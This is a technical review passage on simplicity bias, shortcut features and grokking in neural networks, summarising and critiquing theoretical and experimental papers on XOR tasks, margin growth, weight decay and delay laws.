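Both results of Lyu and colleagues assume that a linear classifier can separate the data. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) extends the analysis of the early phase to general datasets. Tsoy and Konstantinov again use a network with one hidden layer and the logistic loss. They smooth the ReLU slightly and, for technical reasons, assume an odd number of input dimensions. Early in training, some units align with the directions in which |G| is largest, and the rest stay so small that they hardly affect the output. The number of these directions depends on the data but not on the width of the network. Under a mild condition on the data, the large units then keep nearly the same directions until their weights reach ordinary size.

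Tsoy and Konstantinov follow training to its limit on data with an XOR pattern, whose classes no linear boundary can separate. In two of the dimensions, positive examples cluster around (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and negative ones around (0, 1) and (0, −1). |G| is largest in the directions of these four clusters. A network with enough units almost certainly learns all four directions early in training, and then behaves much like a network with four units.

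In the limit of infinite training, all the normalized weight lies on these four directions. Units pointing in other directions may still exist, but their share of the total weight goes to zero as the early features keep growing. In this sense, simplicity bias intensifies late in training. Margin growth cannot reverse this, because the four-direction solution is a strict local maximum of the normalized margin. Any small change in the direction of the weights would reduce that margin.

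The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The initial weights are small enough, and training follows gradient flow instead of finite or noisy steps.
- The clusters are tight and symmetric, and no example lies exactly at right angles to one of the cluster directions.
- The four-unit network itself converges to equally large units that point along the cluster directions.

Tsoy and Konstantinov give evidence for the last assumption but do not prove it. They show that the four-unit network reaches perfect training accuracy under certain conditions on its initial weights. In a simulation, the units started with sizes between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴. Their sizes became nearly equal, and their directions approached the predicted ones. They also trained an ordinary ReLU network with 4,096 randomly initialized units for 8,192 epochs, and almost all the units ended up in four directions. The same happened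 when the cluster directions were 60° apart instead of 90°.

The four directions make up the correct rule, so this dataset contains no shortcut. The theorem therefore shows that late training concentrates the weights on features learned early, but not that this harms predictions. A dataset that combines an XOR rule with a simpler linear feature is a more direct test.

### Image features from the middle and the end of training

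Tsoy and Konstantinov also tested the idea on image pairs, with ten classes instead of two. During training, each digit always appeared with photographs from the same CIFAR-10 class (digit 0 with the first class, digit 1 with the second, and so on), so q = 0. In the test images, they paired digits and photographs at random and used the photograph's class as the label. They trained a ResNet-18 for 256 epochs, starting from the standard initial weights divided by 32.

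At various points in training, they computed the network's last-layer activations for the test images and rescaled them to a common overall size. They then trained a probe on some of these activations to predict the photograph's class and measured its accuracy on the rest.

The photograph probe's accuracy rose quickly early in training and peaked at about 45%. A network trained on the photographs alone reached around 90%, and a probe for the digits reached about 99%. With a weak penalty on the photograph probe's weights, its accuracy was about 8.1 ± 0.8 percentage points lower at epoch 256 than at epoch 64. Features from the middle of training would therefore have been better for reusing the network to classify photographs.

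Without the penalty, accuracy did not fall, but the probe needed weights about 50 times as large. The network still held the information about the photographs, but it was so small relative to the digit features that only a probe with very large weights could use it. This fits the theory, in which late training shrinks the relative size of other features instead of deleting them. Most ways of reusing a network would still miss the information, because they penalize large weights or stop before the weights become that large.

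The experiment supports the view that longer training strengthens simplicity bias in the network's representation, but it used only one architecture, and the learning rate changed during the run. The shortcut was also perfect, so there were no exceptions that could keep the photograph features useful. Tsoy and Konstantinov report that simplicity bias also appeared when they left the initial weights at their usual size and when they made the correlation imperfect. They suggest stopping early or adding normalization layers, but note that early stopping may reduce accuracy on data like the training data.

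### Missing the global minimum

In all the proofs about the late phase, the network eventually classifies every training example correctly. But with enough data, early alignment can prevent a network from ever fitting the whole training set. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025) proves this for regression with squared error, where the target is a linear function of d inputs plus random noise. A sufficiently wide network could fit every noisy target exactly. But if the number of examples n is at least of order d³ log d, gradient flow from small weights converges to a solution close to ordinary least squares, however wide the network is.

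With many examples, the function that governs early alignment is close to its average over the whole data distribution. That average has only two important directions, along the true linear function and opposite to it. The units that align with one of them all respond to the same half of the examples, so they all receive the same gradient up to scale, which is proportional to

Σᵢ (error on example i)·xᵢ, summed over that half.

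This sum is zero at the least-squares fit, even though the individual errors are not. The units then stop moving, and no unit points in a direction that would reduce the remaining errors. Longer training does not help because the network has reached a local minimum of the loss.

In an experiment with five inputs and 10,000 hidden units, the threshold was about 3,000 examples. With 500 examples, the network fitted all the targets, and 31% of its units had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the least-squares direction. With 5,000, it did not fit all the targets, and 91% of its units were that close to the least-squares direction. The effect appeared even though the inputs and initial weights did not satisfy the theorem's stricter conditions, so it does not depend on them. The network also predicted new data better when it did not fit the noise.

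For classification, the same argument gives two different outcomes. With the logistic loss, the gradient shared by a group of aligned units is the sum of force × yᵢxᵢ over the examples that activate them. If a linear classifier can separate those examples, this sum is never zero at finite weights, so the units keep growing until they classify all of them correctly. In this case, early alignment can reduce the final margin, as it does with the three added points, but it does not leave training errors.

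If no linear classifier separates the training examples, their gradients can cancel at finite weights while some examples are still misclassified. This could happen when a shortcut has exceptions and the stable feature requires directions that no unit represents. The network would then keep the shortcut, continue to misclassify the exceptions, and never enter the late phase. This is an extrapolation from Boursier and Flammarion's proof for regression. They do not prove it for classifiers, and they note that in practice classifiers often fit their training data, while fitting is much harder for regression networks.

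The noisy slab experiment is consistent with that observation. Early alignment did not prevent its networks from memorizing most of the exceptions one by one. They fitted nearly all of the 40,000 examples but still used a simple boundary, based on the linear coordinate, for new examples. The experiment does not contradict the theorem, because its weights did not start especially small and it used far fewer examples than d³ log d, which is about 490,000 for 50 coordinates.

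## A linear shortcut competing with an XOR rule

In the noisy slab experiment, the networks memorized the exceptions to the shortcut, so they didn't need the features that explained them. If every batch consists of newly drawn examples, a network can't memorize the exceptions, and they keep causing errors until it learns a rule that covers them. Researchers study this situation with Boolean data, in which each input is a string of bits equal to +1 or −1.

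In the simplest version, the label is y = −x₁x₂, which is +1 when the first two bits differ and −1 when they match. This exclusive-or (XOR) of the two bits is the stable feature. Neither bit alone predicts the label, and no linear classifier can compute the label from both. A third bit, the shortcut, equals y on a fraction 1 − q of the examples and −y on the rest. The remaining bits are random.

For any q above zero, every combination of bits occurs, so the maximum-margin solution has to satisfy the same constraints as when the third bit is random. Glasgow (2023) notes in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* that when the third bit is random, a network with one hidden layer and the largest normalized margin has weights only in the XOR directions. The maximum-margin solution therefore doesn't use the shortcut however small q is, as with the four-point dataset. At q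 = 0, if only the first three bits matter, the shortcut can give every example a margin of 1 using weights with a squared length of 4, compared with about 5.7 for XOR.

### How the shortcut delays the stable feature

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built Boolean datasets in which the shortcut is also a function of several bits. In their parity datasets, each feature is the product of its own group of bits, so XOR is a two-bit parity with the sign reversed. A typical dataset has a 4-bit shortcut, a 10-bit stable feature and q = 0.1. They trained networks with 100 hidden units by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on fresh batches of 64 examples, and compared the networks' predictions with each feature on balanced data, where the two features are unrelated.

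The networks learned the shortcut before the stable feature. Qiu and colleagues measured the delay as the number of epochs until the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the stable feature, which corresponds to 97.5% accuracy on balanced data. Simpler shortcuts caused longer delays, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the stable feature slowed learning. The delay hardly changed as q fell to about 0.2, then rose steeply as q fell further. Even at q = 0.01, the network eventually fitted the stable feature perfectly.

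The network learns the shortcut first because the shortcut has the larger gradient at the start of training. With n bits, each additional pair of bits in a parity reduces its initial gradient by a factor of about n. The shortcut's imperfect correlation with the label multiplies its gradient by 1 − 2q, but this reduction is usually far too small to cancel the shortcut's advantage.

Once the network has learned only the shortcut, its best output has size

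g = ln((1 − q)/q),

the same value that the shortcut's contribution approached early on in the four-point dataset. Majority examples then have margin g and pull with force q, while minority examples have margin −g and pull with force 1 − q. Multiplied by the groups' shares, both pulls equal q(1 − q). They cancel on the shortcut, because the groups pull it in opposite directions, but they add up to 2q(1 − q) on the stable feature. Without any correlation, the total would be one half.

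The network therefore learns the stable feature at 4q(1 − q) times the normal speed. This factor is 0.64 at q = 0.2, 0.36 at q = 0.1 and 0.04 at q = 0.01, which fits the steep rise in the delay as q falls below 0.2. The calculation assumes that one part of the network has learned the shortcut completely and that the rest still outputs values near zero. Qiu and colleagues do not prove that training reaches this state.

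Networks also don't always learn the two features one after the other. Qiu and colleagues also used staircase functions, which take the sign of a sum such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. Learning the short products helps a network learn the longer ones, and their networks learned parts of both features at the same time. This is a problem for methods that use an early model's errors to identify the minority group. On the staircase data, the intersection of the predicted and actual minority groups was always less than half their union.

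### Three phases when the shortcut is nearly perfect

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, by LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), analyzes training from random weights rather than assuming that the network has already learned the shortcut. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) has an earlier theorem stating that a shortcut with little noise almost entirely determines a network's early output. That analysis uses the squared loss and treats the network as nearly linear in its weights. LaBonte and Muthukumar use the logistic loss and train both layers of a ReLU network together.

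The network outputs the average of b·ReLU(w·x) over its hidden units, where w is a unit's input weight vector and b is its output weight. Each w starts with a small length θ, and each b starts at θ or −θ. Let v be a unit's weight on the shortcut bit, and let u be the length of w's component in the useful XOR direction. That direction is along (1, −1) in the first two bits if b is positive and along (1, 1) if b is negative.

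In the first phase, v comes to have the same sign as b in every unit. With d input bits and learning rate η, v starts at roughly θ/√d in size, and each step moves it by about ηθ toward the sign of b. Units that start with the wrong sign therefore cross zero within about √(log d/d)/η steps.

In the second phase, the shortcut weight grows exponentially because increasing either |b| or |v| increases the gradient on the other weight. After about log log d/η further steps, v has grown from a small fraction of θ to θ times a power of log d.

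The XOR weight grows much more slowly because most of its gradient cancels. Examples whose first two bits are (1, −1) or (−1, 1) have a positive label, and the two kinds pull a unit with positive b in opposite directions along (1, −1). If the unit is active on both, the pulls cancel. Only examples that activate the unit in one case but not the other contribute, and these are rare while u is small. The XOR weight can also grow exponentially, but the constant part of its growth is smaller by a factor of about √d, so the shortcut has a large head start.

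By the end of this phase, the network's prediction equals the shortcut bit on almost every input, so it gets nearly all minority examples wrong. The proof up to this point works for any fixed q below 0.5. Only the third phase, which takes most of the training time, requires a nearly perfect shortcut.

During the third phase, nearly all majority examples have a margin close to some value m, and nearly all minority examples have a margin close to −m. This m is roughly the average of v² over the units. In one step,

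- v changes by about η·v·(1/(1 + e^m) − q);
- u grows by at most about η·e^(−m)·v²·u, apart from a very small constant term and with v² taken at its largest value across units.

As the margin m grows, the gradient from the majority examples shrinks to about e^(−m), which slows the growth of the XOR feature. The shortcut's growth slows too, but v keeps rising as long as e^(−m) is larger than q. The margin reaches about log log d, where e^(−m) is about 1/log d. The XOR weight therefore grows by no more than a power of log d during the whole phase and remains negligible.

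The theorem requires several conditions for large d:

- q is much smaller than 1/log d;
- the initial weights are small, with θ below a negative power of log d but not below a certain negative power of d;
- the network has more than about log⁵ d hidden units, but at most polynomially many;
- the learning rate is below about 1/log³ d but not extremely small;
- each batch has many more than d·log⁶ d/θ² fresh examples.

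Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C) for a large constant C, accuracy after on the order of log d/η steps is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority and at most d^(−C) on the minority. If θ is only a negative power of log d, the number of steps is smaller by a factor of log log d.

LaBonte and Muthukumar chose this time because Glasgow had proved that SGD learns XOR within about log d/η steps when the data contain no shortcut. In Glasgow's result, SGD needs about d examples in total, up to powers of log d. A nearly perfect shortcut therefore prevents the network from learning XOR in the time it would take without the shortcut, but the theorem does not rule out that the network learns XOR later. When θ is a negative power of d, the small initial weights may also contribute to the delay, since LaBonte and Muthukumar expect them to slow XOR learning further.

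The margins in this proof are small, since log log d is only about 2.6 for a million input bits. The network is still far from classifying the training distribution correctly, so the theorem describes training before the late phase. The XOR feature gets too little gradient because the majority examples contribute little by this point and the minority is too small to make up for it.

### Why a fixed minority share changes the outcome

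If q stays fixed, the minority examples eventually stop the shortcut from growing. The change in v is zero when 1/(1 + e^m) = q, or m = g. At this point, the network still misclassifies the minority examples, and each of them still pulls on the XOR feature with force 1 − q. The total pull on XOR settles at 2q(1 − q) instead of shrinking further, as it does when q is negligible.

LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate how long XOR then takes to catch up. They reduce the network to a single representative unit and assume that its output weight stays equal in size to its shortcut weight v. The majority's margin is then v(u + v) and the minority's is v(u − v). Let F₊ and F₋ be the total pulls of the two groups:

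F₊ = (1 − q)/(1 + e^(v(u+v))), F₋ = q/(1 + e^(v(u−v))).

If τ is the number of steps times the learning rate, the idealized dynamics are

du/dτ = v²·(F₊ + F₋)·u, dv/dτ = v·(F₊ − F₋).

While u is close to zero, v² converges to g. The XOR weight then grows exponentially at a rate of 2q(1 − q)g. Starting from u = s, and ignoring the effect of u on the margins, it reaches v = √g at

τ = ln(√g/s) / (2q(1 − q)g).

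The following table shows this crossing time for s = 0.01. The step counts are for a learning rate of 0.05, as in the paper's smaller simulations. The last column is the average logistic loss while the network uses only the shortcut.

| q | Shortcut margin g | Growth rate of u | Crossing time τ | Steps | Loss before crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.396 | 13 | 250 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.091 | 59 | 1,180 | 0.056 |
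| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.014 | 404 | 8,070 | 0.008 |

These times exclude the period in which the shortcut grows to its equilibrium. They increase mostly because minority examples become rarer. With batches of 5,000, the network trains on about 126,000 minority examples before the crossing at q = 0.1, 59,000 at q = 0.01 and 40,000 at q = 0.001, so fewer are needed as q falls.

A small q also makes it easy to stop training too early. At q = 0.001, a network that has learned only the shortcut is right on 99.9% of new examples and has a loss of 0.008. Most of Shah and colleagues' runs stopped when the training loss fell below 0.01. Under that rule, training would end long before the network learned the XOR rule.

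The crossing time is an estimate for one unit and has not been proved for the full network. The evidence for the full network comes from simulations with 100 input bits and 10 hidden units, where several units developed large XOR weights at around step 500 when q was large enough. In similar runs with 50 units, the average minority margin began negative and eventually became positive, and the network classified both groups perfectly. Larger runs with 1,000 bits and 100 units repeated the comparison across values of q.

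The single-unit formula is flawed for weak correlations. It gives a longer crossing time at q = 0.4 (about 21) than at q = 0.1, although the weaker shortcut at q = 0.4 should interfere less. This happens because the formula assumes that the unit's output weight equals its shortcut weight, so a weak shortcut keeps the output weight small and slows the learning of XOR. In a real network, a unit that learns XOR can increase its output weight without help from the shortcut.

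The assumption that XOR grows inside a unit dominated by the shortcut is also doubtful. If the shortcut weight alone determines when a unit is active, the two opposite pulls on its XOR weight cancel almost completely. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove only an upper bound on the growth of u, and the single-unit model uses a version of this bound as the actual growth. The factor 2q(1 − q) is more reliable, because Qiu and colleagues' calculation gives the same total pull on units that have not learned the shortcut. The factor g depends on the single-unit model, so real crossing times could be considerably longer.

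LaBonte and Muthukumar also offer an informal reason for the recovery, which is that the shortcut overshoots its equilibrium, shrinks, and so stops suppressing XOR. In their idealized dynamics, the recovery does not require an overshoot. If we ignore XOR's effect on the shortcut, v approaches its equilibrium steadily, and XOR still grows because of the misclassified minority. XOR's growth pushes the shortcut down. For q = 0.1, solving both equations together moves the crossing from about 13 to about 16, and by then the shortcut's contribution v² has fallen from 2.2 to about 1.6.

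The minority's margin, v(u − v), reaches zero at the crossing. Until then, the network misclassifies every minority example, and these errors account for at least half of the pull toward XOR. Margin growth after perfect classification therefore can't explain the crossing. The late turn toward the maximum-margin solution is a different process, although it also favours XOR here.

In the same equations, the shortcut's influence declines slowly in the late phase, as it does in the four-point dataset, with its contribution approaching g/2 while XOR's keeps growing. Unlike a linear classifier, which always has the stable feature available, this network must first learn XOR, and its errors on the minority drive that learning.

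On a fixed training set, the network may eliminate those errors without learning the rule. Qiu and colleagues trained networks on 20,000 parity examples instead of fresh batches, and in many runs the final network correlated only weakly with the stable feature. The result depended heavily on the random initial weights. Memorization would explain this, because minority examples that the network has memorized no longer push it toward the rule, but the experiment did not isolate that cause.

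*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) reports a similar result from an older experiment on a much smaller training set. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on 256 strings of 32 bits, half carrying a linear feature and half an XOR feature. The XOR feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the linear feature matched it. In some cases, the linear feature suppressed the XOR feature in the hidden layers even when the linear feature predicted the label less well. Because the XOR rule also has exceptions, the experiment doesn't quite test a shortcut against a perfectly stable feature.

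### What remains of the shortcut

After learning the stable feature, a network may still carry the shortcut in separate hidden units. In Qiu and colleagues' parity and staircase networks, some units had large weights on the shortcut's bits and others on the stable feature's bits. Nearly all the shortcut units kept their role throughout training. The units that eventually learned the stable feature had not developed large shortcut weights early on. A four-layer network showed a similar division, in which stable-feature units in one layer received input mainly from stable-feature units in the layer below.

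Gradient cancellation helps explain the division. Assuming the network's output is already a simple sum of the two features, Qiu and colleagues prove that a unit receives no gradient toward the stable feature if its weights on the shortcut bits are large enough relative to its weights on the stable bits. Such a unit can't easily switch, so other units have to learn the stable feature, and a small network might have too few free units to learn it at all.

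LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same split in their simulations when q was large enough. The units with large XOR weights were exactly those with small shortcut weights, and there were more of them at larger q. In their theory, though, the shortcut first dominates every unit, so some units must later switch to XOR. Qiu and colleagues found stable units that had never specialized in the shortcut. Different starting weights may explain the discrepancy, since the theory requires very small ones, but neither group tested this.

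The evidence that image networks encode the two features in separate units is weaker. Qiu and colleagues refitted the last layer of a Waterbirds network once to predict the bird and once to predict the background. The first refit gave large weights to 135 units and the second to 72, with 6 in common. Two random groups of these sizes, drawn from the 1,622 units active before refitting, would also share about 6. The CelebA counts, 149 and 134 with 12 in common, are similarly close to chance. Qiu and colleagues interpret the small Waterbirds overlap as a separation into two subnetworks. Different units may encode the two features there, but the overlap gives no sign that training separated the features into different units.

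Whether the network keeps its representation of the shortcut depends on q. In the parity experiments, when the correlation was strong, a probe could still recover the shortcut after long training, and the shortcut units kept large weights in both layers, even with weight decay. At q of about 0.4, however, the probe's accuracy and the shortcut weights declined as the network learned the stable feature.

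The shortcut also continued to affect the output. Before refitting, the average last-layer weight in the parity network was 1.53 for stable units and 0.97 for shortcut units. Refitting the last layer on balanced data reduced the average for shortcut units to 0.01, so their large weight came from the training distribution and not from a need for the shortcut.

Qiu and colleagues explain this persistence by holding the stable feature's margin fixed and finding the shortcut contribution with the lowest loss. They state that this contribution goes to zero as the stable margin grows without limit. Solving their equation instead gives a limit of g/2, as in the four-point dataset, so only the shortcut's share of the output goes to zero. Their stated limit therefore understates the shortcut's persistence, because even unlimited training would not remove its absolute contribution.

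Comparing how much of a hidden layer's variation each feature accounts for can be misleading, though. A network can build XOR from simpler logical operations in several ways, while all simple ways of encoding a linear feature are equivalent up to a linear transformation. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that when a network learns an easy and a hard feature together, the easy one accounts for much more of the variation. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted all the input patterns that can make it up. If the shortcut accounts for much of the variation, that may therefore be partly because the network learned it first and can encode it in fewer ways.

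## Weight decay and late switches between solutions

Some networks learn the rule behind their training data long after they have memorized every example. Researchers call this *grokking*, the clearest known case of late training replacing one solution with another. Most explanations give a central role to weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights after the gradient of the loss has almost vanished.

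The standard task is modular addition. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 96 and must predict the remainder when their sum is divided by 97, so the answer for 60 and 50 is 13. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units on 40% of the 9,409 possible pairs. They used plain gradient descent on the whole training set, with a learning rate of 0.002 and weight decay of 10⁻⁴. Within a million steps, the network got every training pair right but did little better than guessing on the others. Around 10 million steps, its test accuracy suddenly rose to 100%.

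Stronger weight decay made the jump happen earlier, until the decay was too strong for the network to fit the training set. Larger initial weights delayed the jump.

### From a kernel predictor to the maximum margin

Lyu and colleagues explain the jump with a theorem about homogeneous networks. The initial weights are α·θ₀, where α is large and θ₀ is a fixed vector for which the network outputs zero. The weight decay is λ, and t is the number of steps times the learning rate.

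At first, weight decay shrinks the weights without changing their direction much, so they are close to αe^(−λt)·θ₀. If δ is the small change relative to θ₀ and the network is homogeneous of degree k, the output is approximately

f(x) ≈ (αe^(−λt))^k · ∇f(θ₀; x)·δ.

The factor in front is so large that a tiny δ fits all the training examples. The network therefore behaves like a *kernel predictor*, a linear classifier on the features ∇f(θ₀; x), which depend only on the initial weights. For modular addition, these features predict unseen pairs poorly.

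Weight decay keeps lowering the factor, and αe^(−λt) reaches 1 at

t = (ln α)/λ.

From about then on, the network can fit the training set only by substantially changing the direction of its weights, which changes its features. Lyu and colleagues prove that this switch is sharp when α is large and λ is correspondingly small. For any small constant c, the network is still the maximum-margin kernel predictor at time (1 − c)(ln α)/λ. At some time before (1 + c)(ln α)/λ, its weights come close to a direction satisfying the KKT conditions for the network's own maximum margin. With the squared loss, the late solution instead satisfies the KKT conditions for fitting the labels with the smallest weight norm.

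In the modular addition experiment, 1/λ is 5 million steps, so a jump at around 10 million steps is the right order of magnitude. Under the formula, initial weights ten times as large would delay the jump by (ln 10)/λ, or about 12 million steps.

The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and a KKT point need not have the largest margin. How far the result applies to shortcuts also depends on the large initial weights. In the proofs about early alignment, which assume tiny initial weights, the hidden units often kept their early directions. With large initial weights, they barely turn during the first phase, so the early solution leaves little structure for the late phase to undo.

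Without weight decay, margin growth leads to the same KKT conditions, but far more slowly. Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with λ = 0 and raised the learning rate in inverse proportion to the loss. Test accuracy climbed gradually from about 0% to 100% as t went from 10¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Margin growth eventually replaced the memorized solution, but at a constant learning rate this would take too long to observe. The delay is not always so extreme. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also finds delayed generalization without weight decay in its own model, where regularization can change the delay or prevent the model from reaching a given test accuracy.

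### When the late solution is worse

Under the same theory, a network can also generalize first and fail later. Lyu and colleagues demonstrate both late generalization and late failure with a "diagonal" network, whose output is linear in the inputs, with a weight of uⱼ² − vⱼ² on input j. The early solution minimizes the sum of the squared weights on the inputs. The shortest u and v that produce a weight wⱼ have a squared length of |wⱼ|, so the best late solution minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which favours using few inputs.

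In their grokking example, only 3 of 100,000 inputs determine the label. Ignoring constants, standard bounds require about 300,000 training examples for the early solution to generalize, but only about 100 for the late one. With 256 examples, the network quickly fitted the training set but failed on new data, then jumped to 100% test accuracy.

In the experiment on the reverse case, called *misgrokking*, a wide gap along a random direction separated the two classes, so many input coordinates each carried a little of the signal. With 32 training examples, the early solution reached 100% test accuracy. After much longer training, accuracy fell to nearly 50% because the later solution relied on few coordinates and discarded most of the signal.

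Neither dataset contains a shortcut, but suppose we add one. One input is a perfect shortcut equal to 2y, and the stable feature appears as y on each of 100 other inputs. The solution with the smallest sum of squares weights each input in proportion to its size, so the stable inputs supply about 96% of the output (100/104). The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values puts all its weight on the largest input, which is the shortcut. A late switch from the first solution to the second would raise the shortcut's share of the output from about 4% to 100%.

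### Fourier features in modular addition

In modular addition the late solution happens to be the right rule. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, show why for a network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs instead of applying ReLU. For numbers a and b, each hidden unit adds

w(c)·(u(a) + v(b))²

to the score of every possible answer c. The margin is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of a wrong one.

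They prove that if the network has at least 4(p − 1) hidden units, where p is the modulus, every unit of a maximum-margin network uses waves of a single frequency ζ:

u(a) = r·cos(φ₁ + 2πζa/p), v(b) = r·cos(φ₂ + 2πζb/p), w(c) = r·cos(φ₁ + φ₂ + 2πζc/p).

Together the units use every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2. The square contains the product 2u(a)v(b). A product of two cosines includes the cosine of the sum of their angles, which here depends only on a + b. Multiplying this cosine by w(c) gives a wave that peaks at the correct answer. The unwanted terms cancel between units with different phases, and the waves of different frequencies all peak together only at the correct answer.

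A unit uses one frequency because spreading its weight over several would reduce its average contribution to the margin. That contribution is a sum with one term per frequency, and each term is the product of three amplitudes. If a unit of fixed size splits its weight evenly over K frequencies, each amplitude falls by a factor of √K and each product by a factor of K√K, so the sum of the K products falls by a factor of √K. Using two frequencies instead of one therefore reduces the contribution by 29%. Some weights without this structure also fit every pair, but their normalized margin is lower.

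The result identifies the maximum-margin network when the training set contains all the pairs, but it does not prove that training on 40% of them produces that network. It also measures the network's size by the cubes of the units' lengths instead of their squares. In an experiment with ReLU and ordinary weight decay, the units were close to the prediction, and a unit typically had about 90% of its power at one frequency.

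### Which solution needs the larger norm

Grokking can model how networks lose shortcuts only if the shortcut solution needs a larger norm than the stable one. The norms must be compared at equal margins because, as Lyu and colleagues point out, a homogeneous network can represent the same classifier at any norm.

Modular addition appears to meet this condition. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Khanh, Hoa and colleagues (2026) found that the squared norm was 7.5 to 28.5 times as large after memorization as after generalization. The four-point dataset also meets the condition, but the linear classifier with 10,000 noise features doesn't, so weight decay favours the shortcut in that classifier. Khanh and colleagues also tested sparse parity, which has no shortcut and where the label is the product of a few bits among many. The final norm was larger than the norm at memorization,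 and generalization was not delayed in any of 15 runs.

Memorization is only loosely analogous to a shortcut, because memorizing a table of sums takes separate weights for each entry, while a shortcut fits thousands of examples with the same few weights. The weight norm of a shortcut solution grows mainly because the network also has to memorize the examples that the shortcut gets wrong. Grokking therefore resembles shortcut removal only when there are enough of these examples or they are hard to memorize.

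Khanh and colleagues derive a law for the delay in steps. If the gradient of the loss is negligible, weight decay shrinks the weights by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step, where η is the learning rate. The time needed to get from the memorizing norm to the generalizing one is then, up to a constant factor,

ln(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖²) / (ηλ).

In 293 training runs, the delay was roughly inversely proportional to the weight decay (R² = 0.97) and to the learning rate (R² = 0.92). In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) prove a more general result with the same timescale. With weight decay λ, training first fits the data as if there were no decay. Then, at times of order 1/λ, the weights drift along the set of solutions in the direction that lowers their norm. The proof assumes that training without decay converges, so it doesn't cover the logistic loss on separable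 data. The drift also lowers the norm only locally, so it may not reach a distant solution with a smaller norm.

A follow-up experiment found that the switch can happen without the norm falling first. Khanh, Viet and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, recorded the norm at which freely trained networks began to generalize. They then trained identical copies, rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. The networks generalized at every norm tested, but a norm 10% higher roughly doubled the time they took. The switch is therefore a change in the direction of the weights. On sparse parity, the follow-up reports grokking at a consistent norm, whereas the earlier paper reported no delay. Differences in set-up may explain the disagreement, but sparse parity is no longer a clear example of a task without a late switch.

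A companion paper, *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), reports that when the networks' norms were matched, a collapse in the representation's spectral entropy, rather than growth of the norm, immediately preceded generalization. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) points out that delays proportional to 1/(ηλ) also occur in linear models whose features never change, so the timing doesn't settle the mechanism either.

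### A delay law for shortcuts

A preprint from March 2026 extends the delay law from memorization to shortcuts. It assumes a hierarchy of solutions that all fit the training data, in which shortcut solutions have large norms and solutions based on stable features have smaller ones. Weight decay then moves the network down the hierarchy after a delay proportional to

ln(‖θ_shortcut‖² / ‖θ_stable‖²) / (ηλ).

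With ηλ = 10⁻⁴ per step, the predicted delay is about 36,000 steps for a ratio of 37 and 11,000 for a ratio of 3, so a ratio 12 times as large makes the delay only 3.3 times as long. These figures are rough because the law omits a constant. The update rule in the preprint's proof shrinks the squared norm about four times as fast, which would give delays of 9,000 and 2,700 steps.

The proof has a more serious gap. It treats the loss gradient as zero on the shortcut solutions, so only weight decay and noise change the weights. But weight decay alone shrinks all weights by the same factor, which does not change the predictions of a homogeneous network. The weight norm can therefore fall to the level of the stable solution while the network still relies entirely on the shortcut. As the margins shrink, the gradient eventually becomes significant again, but the proof does not show that it moves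 the weights toward the stable feature.

The main experiment added a coloured border to CIFAR-10 photographs, with one colour for each of the ten classes. In training, 5% of the photographs had a border of the wrong colour (q = 0.05). A six-layer convolutional network trained for 200 epochs with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. The table gives its final accuracy on test photographs without borders.

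| Weight decay | Fall in squared norm from its peak | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.001–0.01) | under 1% | 58–69% |
| Medium (0.05–0.3) | up to 21.6% | 55–58% |
| Strong (0.5–1.0) | 42–64% | 26–44% |

The preprint predicts that weak decay preserves the shortcut and medium decay removes it, and a figure caption states that clean accuracy peaked at medium decay. The reported numbers contradict both, since clean accuracy was highest under weak decay. The preprint acknowledges that the delay also did not scale with 1/λ as predicted (r = −0.43).

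The length of the runs makes the weak-decay result more informative. With 50,000 photographs in batches of 256, 200 epochs are about 39,000 steps, during which the learning rate fell from 0.001 to nearly zero. At λ = 0.001, weight decay by itself would have shrunk the weights by only about 2% over the whole run. Whatever the network learned about the objects in the photographs must have come from the gradient of the loss, probably including the contribution of the roughly 2,500 photographs with the wrong border.

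A second set of runs, at λ = 0.1, varied the shortcut's strength. Clean accuracy was 78.2% at q = 0.5, 74.8% at q = 0.2 and 58.5% at q = 0.05. With a perfect shortcut (q = 0), it was 10.2%, which is chance for ten classes. The preprint attributes this decline to a growing norm gap that delays the switch and finally prevents it. But under the preprint's own formula, a larger gap should only delay the switch, and the delay should grow only logarithmically. The result at q = 0 fits the reverse norm order better. With no exceptions to memorize, a network can separate the classes by the border alone, probably with smaller weights than it needs to recognize the objects.

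The preprint is inconsistent about which solution has the larger norm. In its theory, the shortcut solution does, but in a passage about abilities that appear suddenly in large language models, the shortcut solution has the smaller norm. The preprint also reports, for the same settings (λ = 0.1 and q = 0.05), both that the total norm peaked and then fell and that the norm grew throughout training.

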